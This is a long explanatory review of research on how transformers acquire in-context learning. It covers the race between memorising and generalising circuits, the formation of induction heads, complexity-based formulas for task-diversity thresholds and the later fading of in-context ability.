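Language models acquire some in-context abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on ordinary text. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly. The timing varied between runs but was earlier on average in larger models. When they took a model from just before the jump and gave it the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after, most of the ability appeared at once. Learning where to attend seems to be the bottleneck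 in these models too, though they did not test whether memorisable text removes that bottleneck.

The closest test of skewed data is *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), in which Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained transformers on invented biographies. The models went through a plateau before they could recall facts about individuals, and its length was almost proportional to the number of people. Making some people appear more often than others shortened the plateau, most of all when a person's frequency was inversely proportional to their rank raised to a power of 0.6–0.8. Training on a subset of the people first and then adding the rest let the models store even more facts. These experiments used realistic sentences, but the ability that appeared after the plateau was in-weights learning rather than in-context learning.

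Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, tested the order of the data on a larger scale, training a model of about 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text. They selected 1.2 billion tokens that help the model form the attention steps for finding and copying earlier items, and moved them to the start of training. After 82 billion tokens, the model matched the final performance of ordinary training. Early data can therefore have a lasting effect, but the result doesn't show that memorisable text helps, because the selected text exercises in-context copying.

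Training also may not progress simply from memorising to general learning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested language models during training on examples with reversed labels, such as "negative" for a favourable film review. The models frequently switched between following the examples and giving the memorised answer. Liu and colleagues do not expect the benefit of small data sets to be directly visible in much real-world text, partly because the web already contains so many near-duplicates. Ordinary text may therefore already supply the repetition that Kirsch and colleagues had to add by hand, but testing this would require training language models with and without that repetition.

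## Competing circuits: learning speed and storage capacity

A network may generalise because it lacks the capacity to memorise all its training tasks, or because it learns the general method before it has memorised them. Both explanations predict that adding tasks favours generalisation, since more tasks take more capacity and longer to memorise. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to test whether the same network could have memorised its training set, and whether the number of tasks at which it starts to generalise shifts when only the speed of learning changes.

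Gautam Reddy's group at Princeton University gathered evidence on both learning speed and storage capacity from transformers with one or two layers. Its results suggest that learning speed determines whether a network generalises in the first place. The evidence that limited capacity then makes generalisation permanent is weaker.

### Recalling a label or copying it

Nguyen and Reddy began with K items, each a random list of 63 numbers with a fixed label of +1 or −1. Every training sequence contained 100 of these items with their labels, followed by a copy of one of them without its label. The network could recall the missing label from training, or find the matching item in the sequence and copy its label. A larger K means more to memorise, so K plays the same role as task diversity, although it counts items rather than tasks.

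Accuracy on new items measured in-context learning, and accuracy on training items with no duplicate in the context measured memory. A one-layer transformer trained on far fewer than 10,000 items memorised the labels and did not learn to copy them from the context. When trained on far more, it learned to copy and memorised almost nothing. Its accuracy on new items stayed at chance for a long time and then jumped to nearly 100%.

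To explain these results, Nguyen and Reddy built a simpler model in which memory and copying are separate. Its score for the label +1 is

z = φ(x) + w × Σ aⱼℓⱼ

and the probability of that label is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The feed-forward part, φ(x), depends only on the query x, so it can memorise labels but not use the context. The attention part averages the labels ℓⱼ in the context, weighted by the share of attention aⱼ that each item receives. A number β controls how strongly attention favours items that resemble the query, and w controls how much the resulting average counts.

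Random items with many dimensions hardly resemble one another, so only the query's copy stands out. If the context contains N items, the copy's share of attention is

e^β / (e^β + N − 1)

With 100 items, this is 1% at β = 0, 7% at β = 2, 36% at β = 4 and 80% at β = 6. The network can copy reliably only when β and w are both large, and both start near zero.

### How memorising slows in-context learning

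Early in training, the two numbers grow at these rates:

rate of w = (c₁ / N) × (e^β − c₂w)

rate of β = (c₁ / N) × w × e^β

c₁ is the average probability that the feed-forward part alone gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on what this part has memorised. At first w grows slowly and β hardly changes, because β's growth rate is proportional to w. As w increases, β grows faster, and a larger β speeds up the growth of both. This feedback produces a long plateau followed by a sudden jump.

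Memorising slows the process by lowering c₁, which multiplies the growth rates of both w and β. An untrained network has a c₁ of 0.5. Once the feed-forward part gives the right label an average probability of 0.99, c₁ is 0.01, and w and β grow about 50 times more slowly than they otherwise would. If the network memorises every label before the jump, it never learns to copy. This happens even if the two parts share no weights, because both reduce the same error.

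Before the jump, memorising affects copying, but copying does not slow memorising because copying reduces the loss very little. After the jump, copying produces most of the right answers, and memorising becomes much slower.

Nguyen and Reddy measure how much training signal the attention part has received by time t:

I(t) = 2 × (the area under the curve of c₁ from the start of training to t)

If the network memorises nothing, c₁ stays at 0.5 and I(t) equals t. Otherwise I(t) behaves like a clock that slows down as the network memorises. The jump comes when this clock reaches about

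N × √(2π) × e^(−β₀)

where β₀ is the starting value of β. For 100 items and a β₀ of zero, this is about 251, in units that correspond to a fixed number of training steps. If memorising would stop the clock at 200, the network never learns to copy. If it would stop the clock at 300, the network learns to copy first.

This precisely separates the two explanations. A network that lacks the capacity to memorise its data keeps making errors, so it keeps learning and copying eventually appears. A network with enough capacity stops learning once it has memorised the data, so copying appears only if the jump comes before then.

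Nguyen and Reddy trained the feed-forward network by itself to test whether storage capacity or learning speed determined when the transformer generalised. The network memorised up to 10,000 items almost perfectly. For all sizes from 500 to 50,000 items, its errors fell fast enough that memorisation could halt progress towards in-context learning. The transformer that generalised with more than 10,000 items therefore had the capacity to memorise them, and learning speed determined the outcome.

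Uneven data can give even a large network time to develop in-context learning. If item frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 or less, rare items that the network has not memorised account for most of its loss. The theory then predicts in-context learning, which fits Stephanie Chan's results with rare handwritten characters.

### Testing the speed explanation

The total training signal for copying grew in proportion to K^0.7, where K is the number of items, so ten times as many items provided about five times as much signal. The amount of signal needed is proportional to the context length N, so the threshold number of items should be proportional to N^(1/0.7), or about N^1.43. When Nguyen and Reddy trained the original transformer with contexts of different lengths, they measured an exponent of 1.41.

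Doubling the context from 100 to 200 items should therefore raise the threshold from about 10,000 to 27,000. A storage limit alone would not explain this increase, because a longer context only makes the matching item harder to find and does not add labels to memorise.

The theory also explains why runs that differ only in their random seed can end so differently. Across about 250 seeds close to the threshold, with 9,666 items, networks either learned to copy fairly early or had not done so after about 450,000 steps, with few in between. Kirsch and colleagues saw similar all-or-nothing outcomes in 2022.

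The random seed determines β₀, and the signal a network needs to learn to copy falls exponentially as β₀ rises, from about 306 at β₀ = −0.2 to about 205 at β₀ = 0.2. If the accumulated signal levels off at 250, the network with β₀ = 0.2 learns to copy and the one with β₀ = −0.2 never does. Networks rarely learn to copy late in training because the signal has almost stopped accumulating by then.

A less obvious prediction is that an imbalance of labels in the context pushes w in the right direction. If 55 of the 100 items are labelled +1, the query has a 55% chance of being labelled +1, because it is a copy of one of those items. Giving the context's labels a positive weight therefore helps a little even before the network can find the matching item.

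When every context contains exactly 50 labels of each kind, the push disappears and w can drift the wrong way. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 20 networks on such data for each K. Far fewer of these networks learned to copy than those trained on ordinary data, and the threshold was much higher.

These tests used the original transformer, so they support the theory even though its formulas describe a simplified model. However, the task is very simple, since the network only has to find one matching item and copy its label. Nguyen and Reddy accept that capacity may matter in other settings.

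### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, by Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), extends the analysis to a problem in which both speed and capacity seem to matter. A Markov chain generates a sequence of states in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. With ten states, a chain is defined by a 10 × 10 table of probabilities. The researchers drew K random tables before training and generated each training sequence from one of them, so each chain is a task. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict every next state in sequences of up to 256 states.

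The problem comes from *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), which identified four strategies. They differ in what the network counts and whether it uses stored chains.

| | Counts single states | Counts pairs of neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|
| General | Predicts the states that are common in the sequence | Predicts the states that have usually followed the current one |
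| Memorising | Uses the counts to identify a stored chain | Uses the counts to identify a stored chain more reliably |

Suppose there are three states and the sequence so far is A B A B A C A B A. Counting single states, and adding one to each count as in Laplace's rule, makes A the most likely next state, with a probability of 6/12. But A has been followed by B three times, by C once and never by A, so counting pairs with the same rule gives B a probability of 4/7, C 2/7 and A only 1/7. A memorising network instead uses the sequence to identify which stored table it came from, then looks up the probabilities of each state following A.

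In experiments by Gibson and colleagues, networks usually began by counting single states, without using memorised chains. With few training chains, they then learned to identify the chain from single states and, gradually, from pairs. With many chains, they switched abruptly to the general method of counting pairs. With an intermediate number, they learned the general method first and memorised the chains later.

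Park and colleagues trained similar transformers on between 4 and 2,048 chains. After 839 training steps, performance on new chains was abruptly better in networks trained on around 64 chains or more, and above that number it nearly matched performance on the training chains. They also reproduced the networks' predictions almost exactly with a weighted mixture of the four strategies. This fit suggests that the strategies compete, but it doesn't show that the network contains a separate mechanism for each.

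To find the mechanism behind each strategy, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections that affected the predictions formed a different circuit for each strategy.

### The induction head

The general method of counting pairs uses an induction head, which needs two attention layers:

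1. At each position, the first layer looks back one step and adds a record of the previous state.
2. The second layer compares the current state with these records. It attends to the positions whose previous state matches and averages the states found there.

In the example, the current state is A. The states directly after an A are B, B, C and B, so the average is three-quarters B and one-quarter C. This version is called a statistical induction head because it combines all matches instead of copying one. It works for any chain, since the counts come entirely from the sequence.

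Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a new Markov chain for every sequence. The networks learned to predict almost as well as possible. Each time, they first gave every state the same probability, then counted single states and, after a sudden drop in the loss, counted pairs. According to Edelman and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021, and Olsson and colleagues linked them in 2022 to a sudden improvement in the in-context learning of language models.

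Counting single states may delay the formation of an induction head. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains for which single-state counts were useless, the networks learned to count pairs sooner, even when tested on ordinary chains. This resembles the effect that Nguyen and Reddy found with memorised labels. Even a partial solution that involves no memorising lowers the loss and can delay a better one.

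### The circuit that recognises a stored chain

The memorising method that uses pairs starts in the same way but then does something different with the information:

1. The first attention layer adds the previous state at each position.
2. The first feed-forward layer converts each pair of neighbouring states into a list of numbers.
3. The second attention layer averages these lists over the whole sequence. Gibson and colleagues call the result a task vector.
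4. The second feed-forward layer combines the task vector with the current state and produces the probabilities from the stored table.

In symbols, the task vector φ and the prediction are

φ = average of λ(previous state, state) over the sequence

prediction = ψ(current state, φ)

where λ stands for the first two steps and ψ for the last.

The feed-forward layer in step 2 is essential because the network has to represent the pair AB as something other than A plus B. The sequences ABABABAB and AABBAABB follow different rules but contain the same states in equal numbers. If the list for a pair were just the sum of a list for its first state and a list for its second, both sequences would give exactly the same average, and the network could not tell them apart.

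Gibson and colleagues tested this account by replacing the network's task vector while it processed a sequence from one chain. The replacement came from another chain's sequence. The network then used the other chain's table to predict from the current state of the original sequence. This shows that the vector determines which stored table the network uses.

They also trained simple decoders to read information from the vectors. When the number of chains was small enough for the size of the network, the decoders recovered the chain's identity much better than they recovered the pair counts. During training, the information the vectors carried about this identity approached its maximum (5 bits for 32 chains). Researchers can therefore observe task identification directly in these vectors, and others have reported similar vectors in language models.

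The account is less complete for larger sets of 64 or 128 chains. The connections that Gibson and colleagues identified did not reproduce the network's behaviour well on their own, though swapping the task vectors still had the expected effect.

A task vector can represent a new chain instead of pointing to a stored one. Gibson and colleagues built a smaller network that contained only this circuit and could not form an induction head. When the network was trained on very many chains and its task vector had about 100 numbers or more, it predicted new chains as well as the general method of counting pairs. One hundred numbers are enough to hold the whole 10 × 10 table, so the circuit could estimate a new table instead of looking up an old one. When trained on few chains, the network memorised them, even if the vector was large enough to hold the table.

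### Why the induction head appears suddenly

Neither half of an induction head is much use without the other, as with finding an example and copying its label. Gibson and colleagues studied how both halves develop by reducing the transformer to a few adjustable numbers. The two most important are δ, which measures how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and β, which measures how strongly the second layer favours matches.

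If these were the only effects, the benefit would be proportional to β × δ. When both are near zero, a small change to either would barely affect the benefit, and training could just as well make both negative. Two small regularities in the data push both towards positive values.

δ increases because the chains have a slight tendency to return to an earlier state. In a random chain with ten states, the average probability of being in the same state two steps later is about 10.8%, compared with 10% by chance. The state before the current one is therefore a slightly better guess for the next state than an average state, so attending to it helps.

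The regularity that increases β exists even before the records are accurate. At first, the record at each position is an average of the states up to that point. If B often follows A, then A is slightly over-represented in the records at positions containing B. So when the current state is A, attending to positions whose records contain more of A tends to find states that follow A.

Both numbers grow slowly and steadily at first, while the loss hardly changes. Attention depends on them exponentially, so once they are large enough, a little more growth concentrates attention on the right positions and the loss falls sharply.

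Gibson and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the tendency to return. After generating each sequence, they redrew the state before the current one. In the simplified network, β still grew in proportion to training time, but δ grew in proportion to the square of training time, as predicted. One would expect this if δ now depends on β to grow.

The theory also explains why the number of chains has little effect on when the induction head forms. The two regularities are properties of random chains in general, so adding chains slows memorising but does not delay the head. In the full transformer, the head formed after about the same number of steps for every K large enough for it to form.

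For networks trained to predict only the last state, the theory predicts a formation time proportional to N / log N, where N is the sequence length. This prediction matched measurements made with plain gradient descent and a simple position encoding, but failed with the rotary position encoding used in the main experiments. The simplified theory therefore explains why the jump is sudden, but not exactly when it happens in the full transformer.

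### The threshold set by speed

The timing leads to two thresholds, which divide the number of training chains into three ranges.

| Number of training chains | Course of training | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The network memorises and forms no induction head | Memorising is faster |
| About 94 to 7,000 | An induction head forms, and the network later memorises at least some chains | The induction head is faster, but memorising eventually gives a lower loss |
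| Above about 7,000 | An induction head forms and remains | The network cannot store the chains well enough |

Gibson and colleagues located the lower threshold by measuring the share of attention that went to the positions an induction head uses. They counted the head as formed if this share exceeded 45% during the first 10,000 steps. The outcome was again nearly all or nothing, as networks in 64 runs with 94 chains either formed the head early or had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

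One explanation treats the network's prediction as a mixture of two circuits' predictions. Training increases the share of whichever circuit currently assigns a higher probability to the right answer. A circuit with a larger share receives a stronger training signal, so a small early lead grows. The circuit that leads early can therefore dominate even if the other would eventually have made better predictions.

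Two interventions tested whether speed sets this threshold. The first slowed only the general circuit. It reduced the training signal for attention to the previous state by a factor of ten, without changing how the network computed its predictions, and allowed ten times as many training steps. The threshold roughly doubled. Memorising did not slow down, because the memorising method that develops first uses only single-state counts and does not need the previous state.

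The second intervention sped up memorising by giving the second feed-forward layer a label for the chain that had generated the sequence. This raised the threshold about tenfold. Control runs confirmed that the label sped up memorising when there were few chains and did not delay the induction head's formation when there were many.

The first intervention is the cleaner test because it changed neither the network's capacity nor the information it received. Supplying the chain's identity speeds up memorisation, but it also makes the memorised predictions more accurate, because the network no longer has to infer the chain from the sequence. This extra accuracy could account for part of the tenfold increase.

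Further training provides direct evidence against a capacity limit at 94 chains. Networks trained on 128 chains first formed an induction head and later memorised the chains.

A rough count of the weights supports this. A chain with ten states has 90 independent probabilities, so 94 chains contain about 8,500 numbers. The transformer has about 90,000 weights, more than ten times as many. 7,000 chains contain 630,000 numbers, or about seven per weight. This count gives little information about how precisely a network can store the numbers, but it makes a capacity limit plausible at 7,000 chains and unlikely at 94.

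### The threshold set by capacity

The evidence for the upper threshold is indirect, because nobody can observe that a network will never memorise. Its loss keeps falling slowly, so it might still memorise later. Gibson and colleagues instead measured the time from the appearance of the induction head until the training loss fell below that of the ideal general predictor. A network can get below this loss only by using stored information about its training chains.

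This time increased with K roughly in proportion to

1 / (7,000 − K)²

which becomes infinite at 7,000 chains. By this formula, the wait is four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. The estimate of 7,000 comes from fitting the curve, so it depends on the curve keeping its shape beyond the measured points.

The earlier estimate of about 5,000, based on the declining share of chains that a network memorises, involves two extrapolations. The researchers first estimated how many chains each network would memorise if training continued indefinitely, then extended the decline in a straight line to zero. The two estimates agree reasonably well, but both come from the same kind of network and assume that a trend continues. The main training runs went up to only 1,024 chains.

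The smaller network that contained only the task-vector circuit gives some idea of what the limit might be. Gibson and colleagues varied its parts and recorded the number of chains at which it stopped outperforming the general predictor on its training data. Adding a layer to the part that creates the task vector made almost no difference. Removing a layer from the part that turns this vector into probabilities lowered the number about tenfold, while lengthening the task vector raised the number. This suggests that recognising a chain is fairly easy and that retrieving its table is the bottleneck.

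The experiment supports a capacity limit but does not fully separate capacity from speed. Each run lasted 400,000 steps, so a network that was merely slow to memorise would have looked like one that could not memorise. The smaller network also had a deeper retrieval part than the full transformer, so its limits do not apply directly to the transformer. Gibson and colleagues call the upper threshold a hypothesis and describe capacity as its likely cause.

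Limited storage capacity is also not enough to make a network generalise. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers of widths from 8 to 512 on up to 10,000 chains with 30 states. Wide networks memorised small sets of chains, and generalised by forming induction heads when trained on large sets. Networks with a width of 32 or less, trained on many chains, could not memorise them but did not form induction heads either. Training lasted only 10,000 steps, so some of these networks might have improved with more training.

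Lepage and colleagues also trained networks on a single chain whose states they renamed at random for every sequence. These networks generalised about as well as networks that saw a new chain every time. Thirty states can be renamed in about 10³² ways, so memorising each version was infeasible, while an induction head worked for all of them. Like shuffling the labels in image classification, renaming the states favours general learning without making the network smaller.

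Earlier results also differ in which threshold they report. The regression threshold of Raventós and colleagues, above which more training strengthened generalisation, corresponds to the upper threshold, where generalisation becomes permanent. The threshold of about 10,000 items in Nguyen and Reddy's model corresponds to the lower one, where generalisation first appears.

Lu and colleagues' linear-attention theory leaves out learning speed, because they directly calculate the weights that minimise the training loss instead of following how training reaches them. In their theory, the transition depends on what a single attention layer can represent and on which directions the training tasks cover. Gibson and colleagues argue that both kinds of explanation can be right, since some experiments show a race between circuits and others show a limit on what the network can represent. Both are compatible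 with the rival idea that training favours simpler predictors, because a simpler method may be quicker to learn.

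## The trade-off between fit and complexity

Training may produce a simple method first because it is quicker to learn, but it may also favour simplicity regardless of learning speed. On this view, which predictor training produces depends on how well each one fits the training data and how complex it is. The memorising predictor fits better, but it has to contain a description of every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks, while the generalising predictor's does not.

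The urn example shows the trade-off if we treat prediction as a way to shorten messages. Suppose someone wants to send the results of many sequences of 100 draws in as few bits as possible. With a suitable code, an outcome that the predictor gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make shorter messages. On the three training urns, the memorising predictor saves about 1.6 bits per sequence compared with Laplace's rule. But the receiver also needs a copy of the predictor, and the memorising one includes a table of urns. If the table takes 96 bits, or 32 per urn, the savings offset it after 60 sequences. Until then, Laplace's rule gives the shorter total message. More urns would make the table longer and the saving per sequence smaller, so it would take more sequences to offset the table.

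### A weighted average of two predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formula for transformers. Their approach comes from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to an environment under limited resources. They model a network trained for N steps on D tasks as a weighted average:

prediction = p × memorising prediction + (1 − p) × generalising prediction

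Each of the two predictors is already a Bayesian average over tasks, and the network averages over the predictors in turn. The weight p depends on N and D but not on the sequence that the network is reading. Its log-odds are

log( p / (1 − p) ) = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training tasks. It equals the generalising predictor's average loss on those tasks minus the memorising predictor's. ΔL shrinks as D grows, because the two predictors become more alike.

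N^(1−α) measures how much evidence training has provided after N steps. For an ideal learner, every step would count equally, so the evidence would grow in proportion to N. In a real network, the gap between the loss and its final value usually shrinks as 1/N^α, so later steps contribute less. Adding up these contributions gives N^(1−α) times a constant. With α = 0.5, four times as many steps provide twice the evidence. The constant γ sets the scale and depends on details such as the batch size.

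ΔK is the complexity gap:

ΔK = log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

K_M and K_G are the complexities, in bits, of the memorising and generalising predictors. Ideally, they would be Kolmogorov complexities, the lengths of the shortest programs that produce the predictions, but no algorithm can compute these. Wurgaft and colleagues instead estimated them by compressing the Python code for each predictor, together with any numbers it needs, such as the table of urns. They tried four standard compression programs and used the size of the smallest result.

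The exponent β controls how strongly complexity counts. Suppose both predictors need 2,500 bits of code and the memorising one needs another 7,500 bits to store its tasks. With β = 1, the odds before training would be 2⁷⁵⁰⁰ to 1 against memorising, a far stronger preference against it than transformers show. With β = 0.5, the difference in brackets is 100 − 50, and ΔK is about 35. Doubling the number of tasks raises ΔK to about 57.

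### When memorising overtakes

Early in training there is little evidence, so the complexity gap dominates and the generalising predictor has most of the weight. The evidence keeps growing while the gap stays fixed. The two predictors have equal weight at step

N* = ( ΔK / (γ × ΔL) )^(1/(1−α))

The table shows some illustrative values, with γ = 1.

| Complexity gap ΔK | Loss gap ΔL | N* if α = 0 | N* if α = 0.5 |
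|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 200 | 40,000 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 400 | 160,000 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 800 | 640,000 |

With α = 0.5, doubling the complexity gap at a fixed loss gap quadruples the time to memorisation, N*. Halving the loss gap as well quadruples it again. Adding tasks widens the complexity gap and narrows the loss gap, so a moderate increase in their number can push N* beyond any practical training run. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the task-diversity threshold this way.

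The switch to memorising is fairly quick once it starts. In the first row with α = 0.5, the memorising predictor's weight rises from 6% after 30,000 steps to 91% after 50,000.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on urns, linear regression and a classification problem with noisy copies of labelled items. For each of 72 combinations of problem, context length, dimension and network width, they trained transformers on 11 different numbers of tasks, from 4 to 4,096. They then fitted α, β and γ on 80% of the combinations of N and D and kept the rest for testing.

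The formula reproduced the transformers' outputs closely. The mean R², the share of variation it accounted for, was 0.97 in regression. Mean agreement was 0.92 in classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for urns. Part of this success is easy to achieve, because when there are many tasks the two predictors give similar answers and almost any weight fits. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far each transformer's outputs had moved from the generalising predictor towards the memorising one, without using this measure in the fit. Its correlation with the weight p was at least 0.98 in all three problems, which is more informative than the close match in outputs.

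They also tested the predicted time to memorisation. In the urn problem, this time grew faster than the number of tasks, as the formula implies. For the largest numbers of tasks, they trained for up to 10 million steps, and memorisation came later than predicted.

Some of the agreement depended on adjustments. The formula doesn't apply at the very start of training, when a network resembles neither predictor, so Wurgaft and colleagues left that period out. In three classification conditions, the two predictors had about equal compressed sizes when there were few tasks, yet the transformers showed a clear bias towards memorising. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied the generalising predictor's size by five. Copying a label from a matching example takes little Python code, but it may be much harder for a transformer than storing a few items.

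Wider feed-forward layers led to more memorisation, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger networks penalise complexity less. However, they fitted β separately for each width, so the formula describes this effect without predicting it.

### Complexity in the network's weights

Measuring complexity by the length of compressed code leaves out the network that has to carry out the computation. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured complexity in the trained weights with the local learning coefficient, λ. It is defined using the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher than the trained network's. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Halving ε halves the volume if λ is 1 and divides it by 1,024 if λ is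 10. A solution with a low λ still works after many small changes to its weights, so training doesn't have to specify them precisely.

Carroll and colleagues estimated λ by letting the weights drift at random near their trained values and recording how much the loss rose on average. The coefficient matters because of a result in Bayesian statistics. After n samples, the log-odds in favour of the memorising solution are approximately

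n × Δℓ − Δλ × log n

where Δℓ is its advantage in loss and Δλ is the amount by which its coefficient is higher. The advantage grows faster than the penalty, so the preference moves from the simple solution to the accurate one. With Δℓ = 0.01 and Δλ = 10, this happens after about 9,100 samples. Doubling Δλ delays it to about 19,800, slightly more than twice as long, whereas doubling ΔK in Wurgaft's formula with α = 0.5 takes four times as long. The formulas agree on the direction of the change but not on its timing. Carroll and colleagues use theirs only for qualitative predictions.

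Two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights, trained on the eight-dimensional regression problem, ended up memorising when trained on up to 128 tasks and close to ridge regression when trained on 362 or more. Among the memorising networks, λ rose with the number of tasks. It passed the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks at which networks began to approach ridge regression before memorising, as the theory predicts.

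But the estimate stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. They could measure λ only for solutions their networks reached, and networks trained on many tasks never memorised. The theory explains this by the high complexity of memorising many tasks, but that complexity has not been measured.

The same experiments give some independent support to the idea that two predictors compete. Carroll and colleagues looked for the main directions in which the networks' outputs varied during training, without referring to either predictor. The second most important direction matched the difference between memorising and ridge regression. The top two directions together covered only 27.5% of the variation, so the outputs also varied in many other ways.

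### Occam's razor within a sequence

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) also connects in-context learning with message length. In prequential coding, the sender encodes each item using a model fitted to the items already sent, and the receiver fits the same model to decode it. The total message length is the sum of −log₂ p over all items, where p is the probability the model gave each item. This sum equals the training loss of a sequence model, measured in bits. A learner that infers a good rule from few examples produces a short message. Simple rules usually need fewer examples, so training favours learners that infer simple rules.

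To test this, Elmoznino and colleagues compared ordinary training with a version in which the transformer had to predict the label of an example already in its context. The transformer had to condense the context into a short list of numbers, so it couldn't look the label up. After ordinary training, it predicted the labels of new examples better when the context was short, and the two versions did equally well when the context was long. When the examples came from a noisy cubic curve, the transformer trained to predict labels already in its context fitted needlessly complicated curves to them.

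This argument is about the rule a model infers from its context. It doesn't explain why training would produce the generalising predictor, since the memorising one has a lower loss on the training tasks and so gives shorter messages. As in the urn example, a complete message would also have to include the predictor. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge this extra length, but the training loss doesn't include it. They suggest that future methods could also minimise the learner's complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues cite Elmoznino and colleagues' paper as reaching a similar conclusion to their own, but their formula depends on the further assumption that training already penalises the learner's complexity.

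### Does the fit explain the behaviour?

The formula summarises 11 training runs with three parameters, so it does more than restate the data. Park and colleagues had fitted separate weights for every combination of training time and number of tasks. That approach would take over 900 parameters for many of Wurgaft's 72 combinations and could not predict untested conditions. Removing any of the formula's three parameters made the fit worse, but these comparisons are between versions of the same formula. They show that behaviour follows a regular pattern, which other causes could also produce.

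Turnbull and Simon checked the cause by changing how hard the tasks were to memorise without changing their number. They altered the kurtosis of pools of 256 tasks, which delayed memorisation. A table of the tasks should compress to about the same size in their two symmetrical pools, so compressed size alone can't explain the delay. They also found that the pools' memorising predictors differed too little to explain it. Their result still supports a preference for simplicity, if simplicity is measured by the degree of the polynomial terms a network has to learn. Unlike Wurgaft and colleagues, they didn't fit curves to training runs.

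Changing the speed of learning is a harder test for all the complexity measures. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, slowing only the general circuit roughly doubled the number of tasks needed for it to form. The intervention did not change either ideal predictor, so ΔL and the compressed sizes stayed the same. It also did not change λ, which depends on the loss around a given set of weights and not on how training reaches them. A theory based only on these quantities therefore predicts no change in the number of tasks needed.

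Wurgaft's formula could accommodate the result, but one would have to refit its parameters after seeing the outcome. In its derivation, the initial preference for each predictor depends on the training method as well as the network, so slowing a circuit could make the general predictor less favoured. If the slowdown only reduced γ, the formula would predict more generalising, but the experiment found less.

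Their results also suggest that optimisation matters. With a constant learning rate, some transformers stopped moving towards the memorising predictor before they reached it. Gradually lowering the rate made them follow the predicted course more closely. In regression, this worked with a 500-step warm-up but not with a 5,000-step one, although the tasks and both predictors were the same. The formula has no term for the random seed, which can determine whether a network near the threshold memorises or generalises.

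Wurgaft and colleagues reply that their account is deliberately top-down. It predicts behaviour from the data and a few general constraints, without specifying how gradient descent produces that behaviour. They note that the same transitions occur in the urn problem, where a one-layer transformer never forms an induction head, so an explanation based on that circuit can't cover every case. They think the trade-off explains what drives the competition between circuits. Gautam Reddy, whose group carried out the speed experiments, co-wrote the paper.

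Both accounts can therefore be useful. If simple predictors are usually quicker to learn, complexity will predict which one appears first even when speed is the direct cause. The slowed-circuit experiment separated the two, and its result favours speed. However, it covers only the early competition, a period that Wurgaft and colleagues mostly exclude. It also used Markov chains, for which their formula would need four predictors instead of two. Treating the predictors as separate rivals may also be too simple. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh et al., 2025) found that competing strategies share parts of their circuits and that one can help the other to emerge.

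The accounts disagree about very long training. Both complexity formulas imply that a model will eventually memorise any finite set of tasks on which memorising has a lower loss, whereas a limit on storage could prevent this permanently. Raventós and colleagues found that above their threshold, more training brought transformers closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that this would continue indefinitely. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformers moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, but approached the memorising predictor faster. This trend was observed only within 100,000 steps, and the transformers had not yet begun to move away from ridge regression.

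Carroll and colleagues could not establish why their networks stayed with ridge regression either. They consider limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility during training as possible explanations. Limited capacity seems unlikely, since 362 tasks contain only about 2,900 numbers and the network has 2.65 million weights. Too little training is not an obvious explanation either, because near the threshold, performance on new tasks was best after about 30,000 of the 150,000 steps, which left plenty of time for the network to memorise the training tasks.

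## Why general learning can fade with longer training

A network can lose in-context learning after acquiring it, even while its training loss keeps falling. Researchers call this transience. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found it by running a familiar experiment for much longer than usual.

Singh and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on the handwritten characters from Stephanie Chan's 2022 study, with 1,600 classes and one fixed label per class. Every sequence was bursty, meaning that three of its eight labelled examples came from the query's class. The network could therefore answer every training query either by copying the label from the context or by recalling it from memory. Chan's runs stopped after 500,000 steps, when in-context learning on such data still looked stable. Singh and colleagues trained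 for up to 50 million steps. In-context accuracy peaked some time after step 500,000, then gradually declined until the ability disappeared.

Repeated sequences can't explain the decline, because the network saw at most 1.6 billion of the roughly 2 × 10²⁷ possible sequences, although it did see the same drawings many times. Stephanie Chan and colleagues had already observed fading on less bursty data, where it was less surprising because some queries had no match in the context and so couldn't be answered by copying.

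Singh and colleagues then varied the network and the data:

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | no consistent effect | about as fast |
| Wider layers | higher | slower |
| More classes | higher | slower |
| 20 drawings per class instead of 10 | higher | faster |
| Skewed class frequencies (Zipf exponent 1) | much later | slow |
| Very skewed frequencies (Zipf exponent 2) | none | none |

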